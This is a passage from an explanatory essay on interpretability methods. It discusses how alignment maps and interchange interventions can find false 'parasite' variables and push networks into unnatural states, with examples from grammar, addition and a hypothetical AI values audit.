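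Two other results show that the maps have practical limits. In the matching task, one candidate algorithm, which copies the first item into an internal variable, stayed at around 50% accuracy with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a non-linear map that was too small. In the language task, the map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. It had apparently memorised facts about particular names, so testing on new ones showed that the match was false.

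### A false feature made from two real directions

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also find variables that a network doesn't use, so allowing only linear maps doesn't exclude all such variables. A stricter rule would allow only rotations, which are linear maps that preserve lengths and angles.

Their simplest example is a competent English model that chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural, so the subject's gender shouldn't matter. Suppose one direction in the model's activations, g, separates masculine subjects from feminine ones, and an unrelated direction, n, controls the verb. Negative values of n give "is" and positive values give "are". An invertible linear alignment map can describe the same activations with the coordinates g and n − 2g. The table uses made-up numbers to show what happens when an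 experimenter swaps g and keeps n − 2g fixed.

| Activations | g | n | n − 2g | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "the man" | −1 | −1 | 1 | is |
| Source: "the woman" | 1 | −1 | −3 | is |
| Base with g from the source | 1 | 3 | 1 | are |

The swap raises g by 2, so n has to rise by 4 to keep n − 2g the same. The verb becomes plural, as if the model had a rule that women take plural verbs, although the model gives "the woman" a singular verb without an intervention. Sutter and colleagues call this variable a parasite feature, because it uses one direction to tell inputs apart and an unrelated direction to change the output.

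Many factors other than 2 would also work in this example. Suppose masculine subjects have values of g from −1.4 to −1 and feminine subjects from 1 to 1.4, while n is always −1. Swapping between a man and a woman changes g by at least 2, so the factor must be more than 0.5 to push n past zero. Swapping between two men changes g by at most 0.4, so the factor must be less than 2.5 to leave the verb alone. Sutter and colleagues' theorem for linear maps gives the general condition. If the inputs in each group are close enough together relative to the distance between the groups, a suitable factor exists and the false algorithm passes every interchange test.

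Rotations are harder to exploit because they can't amplify a small difference in g into a large change in n. A second theorem shows that rotations can still yield parasite features if the two groups are far enough apart along g.

### Grammar and addition

Sutter and colleagues looked for parasite features in real models using maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Each map rotated all the activations, then applied another linear map to just two of the new coordinates. When trained on a billion-parameter Pythia model, these maps made a subject's gender control the number of the verb more strongly than rotations alone did. The result was similar in Qwen2-1.5b, but in GPT2-Medium the two kinds of map did about equally well.

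In a related test, the researchers used sentences that praised or criticised either food or entertainment. They found a map with which swapping the topic changed the model's judgement of the sentiment. On words not used in training, a swap raised the probability of the intended label relative to the other by a factor of 37 on average. Testing on new words therefore didn't expose this false match, although testing on new names had exposed the earlier one.

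The hypothesis that women take plural verbs is implausible, and running the model without any intervention would refute it. The addition task is more worrying because the false algorithm gives the right answers in ordinary use. The language model Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers correctly more than 99% of the time. A natural hypothesis is that it has an internal variable for carrying the one. To test this, an experimenter can run the model on 27 + 64, where the last digits sum to more than 9, and insert the carry value from 18 + 11, where they don't. If the hypothesis is right, the answer should change from 91 to 81.

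Rotations couldn't find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible maps found one with high accuracy. Three checks suggest that it is a parasite:

- The same procedure could make the supposed carry variable change the answer by any number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. The accuracy was at least 96.6% each time, although carrying has nothing to do with adding 3 or 7.
- Deleting the two coordinates that the map had found barely affected the model's arithmetic. Its accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting random pairs of coordinates left it at about 99.1%. Models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part, so this is strong evidence rather than proof.
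- The researchers also moved the model's activations to points all over the plane of the two coordinates, including points that no input reaches. One diagonal separated sums with a carry from sums without one, while the direction at right angles to it changed the answer.

The last check is relevant to choosing an allowed set because the false feature passed the interchange tests, and a wider set of interventions revealed how it worked. For a genuine feature, number agreement between subject and verb, the same check instead showed that ordinary inputs already lay in the region that matched their own output.

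A similar mistake could happen when transferring values. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether an AI recommends discharging patients because it represents them as free of pain. One direction in the AI might separate patients in pain from the others, while an unrelated direction controls the recommendation. A linear map could join the two, and the auditor would conclude that pain affects the AI's decisions when it doesn't. Sutter and colleagues point out that finding a parasitic variable like this doesn't prove the real one is absent, since the network could represent it in a non-linear way.

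### States the network never reaches

A drawback of widening the set of interventions is that it can put the network into states that never arise in normal use. Even interchange interventions can do this, because although each swapped part comes from a real input, the combination may be new.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric example in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, presented at ICLR 2026. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. They prove that enough such swaps will produce a point outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. They also measured three common kinds of intervention on real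 networks, including a version of distributed alignment search, and all three produced states that differed from the natural ones.

These unnatural states are sometimes harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a matrix W, and v is a change for which Wv = 0, then

W(h + v) = Wh.

Adding v to h doesn't change the layer's output, so it doesn't matter that h + v never occurs naturally. A change can also be harmless if it preserves a quantity's sign and later layers respond only to that sign.

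In other cases the network gives the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues constructed a network with three hidden units that answers "A" if any of them is active. Natural class A inputs activate the first or second unit, and no natural input activates the third. To turn a class B input into class A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the two classes. The network then answers "A", but for one of the two class B inputs it does so only because the third unit has become active. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that they had found how the network recognises class A, because the network does not use this mechanism on natural inputs.

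The altered state can also behave normally in one context but not in another. In an extension of the example, the answer also depends on a number supplied by the context. The altered input still gives "A" when this number is below 0.75, but gives a third answer, "C", when it is between 0.75 and 1. No natural input gives "C" in that range. Finding every such change would require testing every context, which Grant and colleagues consider infeasible.

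Whether an unnatural state is a problem also depends on what the experimenter claims. In slides about the work, Grant and colleagues distinguish between claiming to have found a pathway that does something and claiming to have found the pathway that does it. In the network with the silent third unit, that unit can produce the answer "A", which supports the weaker claim but doesn't show that the network normally produces "A" this way.

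### Staying close to natural states

Grant and colleagues also tested a partial remedy. They average the natural states that have the algorithm's variable values a swap should produce, then train the alignment map to produce a state close to that average. In a language model with seven billion parameters, this made the altered states more natural without reducing interchange accuracy. In a small artificial task, it reduced a measure of the altered states' distance from natural ones from 0.032 to 0.007 and kept accuracy above 99%. Maps trained this way also worked better on classes of input left out of the training. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller distance doesn't rule out an active hidden mechanism, and that they have no general way to tell harmful cases from harmless ones.

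For values, the remedy is also limited because it needs natural examples of the combination that the swap is supposed to produce. An AI that has only modelled the painkiller that causes drowsiness has no natural state for relief without drowsiness, which is the test that exposed the bad τ. Keeping to natural states would therefore bring back the main weakness of the performable set.

It also doesn't reliably exclude parasite features. The direction that controls the verb is active in normal use, so a parasite can move the network to a state that it sometimes reaches on other inputs.

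Testing a narrow set of interventions can therefore make a false match look correct. Testing a wide set can lead researchers to reject a good match, or accept a bad one, because of behaviour that the network never shows in practice. But an AI that makes plans may show a wide range of behaviour in practice. When it considers a new drug, for example, it may enter internal states that it never entered during training, and its behaviour in those states will affect which plan it chooses. The test should include unusual states that the AI could reach by thinking about an unusual plan. States that only an experimenter's swap could create are much less informative, but nobody has a dependable way to separate the two.

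### What defenders of the method reply

Geiger co-wrote papers on both sides of an earlier dispute about such false matches. In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov, Geiger and two colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with another that is normally inactive. In a reply the same year, Zhengxuan Wu, Geiger and others argued that using a direction with no effect isn't a fault in itself. According to the summary in *Parasite Features*, they reasoned that later layers may ignore part of a genuine representation. Sutter and colleagues report that Wu and colleagues also argued that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method, and that whether something is an illusion depends on the definition of causality.

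This reply works well against the claim that every such direction is suspect. It is less convincing for the carry variable, where the objection is that the two directions are unrelated. But that objection depends on what counts as unrelated, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they use the idea informally. They suggest that two directions should usually count as unrelated if they concern things that are unrelated in the training data, such as gender and verb number, or if moving along one doesn't shift the point at which the other changes the output.

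Another defence is that a good match should carry over to new cases. Sutter and colleagues list a 2025 paper by Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard among work that stresses robustness and generalisation. Grant and colleagues similarly think that enough test interventions will suffice for many practical projects. The failure on new names supports this defence. But the sentiment map worked on new words and was still false, so the new cases have to break the link between the two directions, not just change the vocabulary.

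The addition experiment suggests an easy extra check for anyone who uses a search to find τ. Before trusting a map that finds "free of pain" in an AI, a designer could run the same search for something absurd, such as a variable that makes patients well if their surname begins with a vowel. If the search finds that too, its success with pain is weak evidence for the map.
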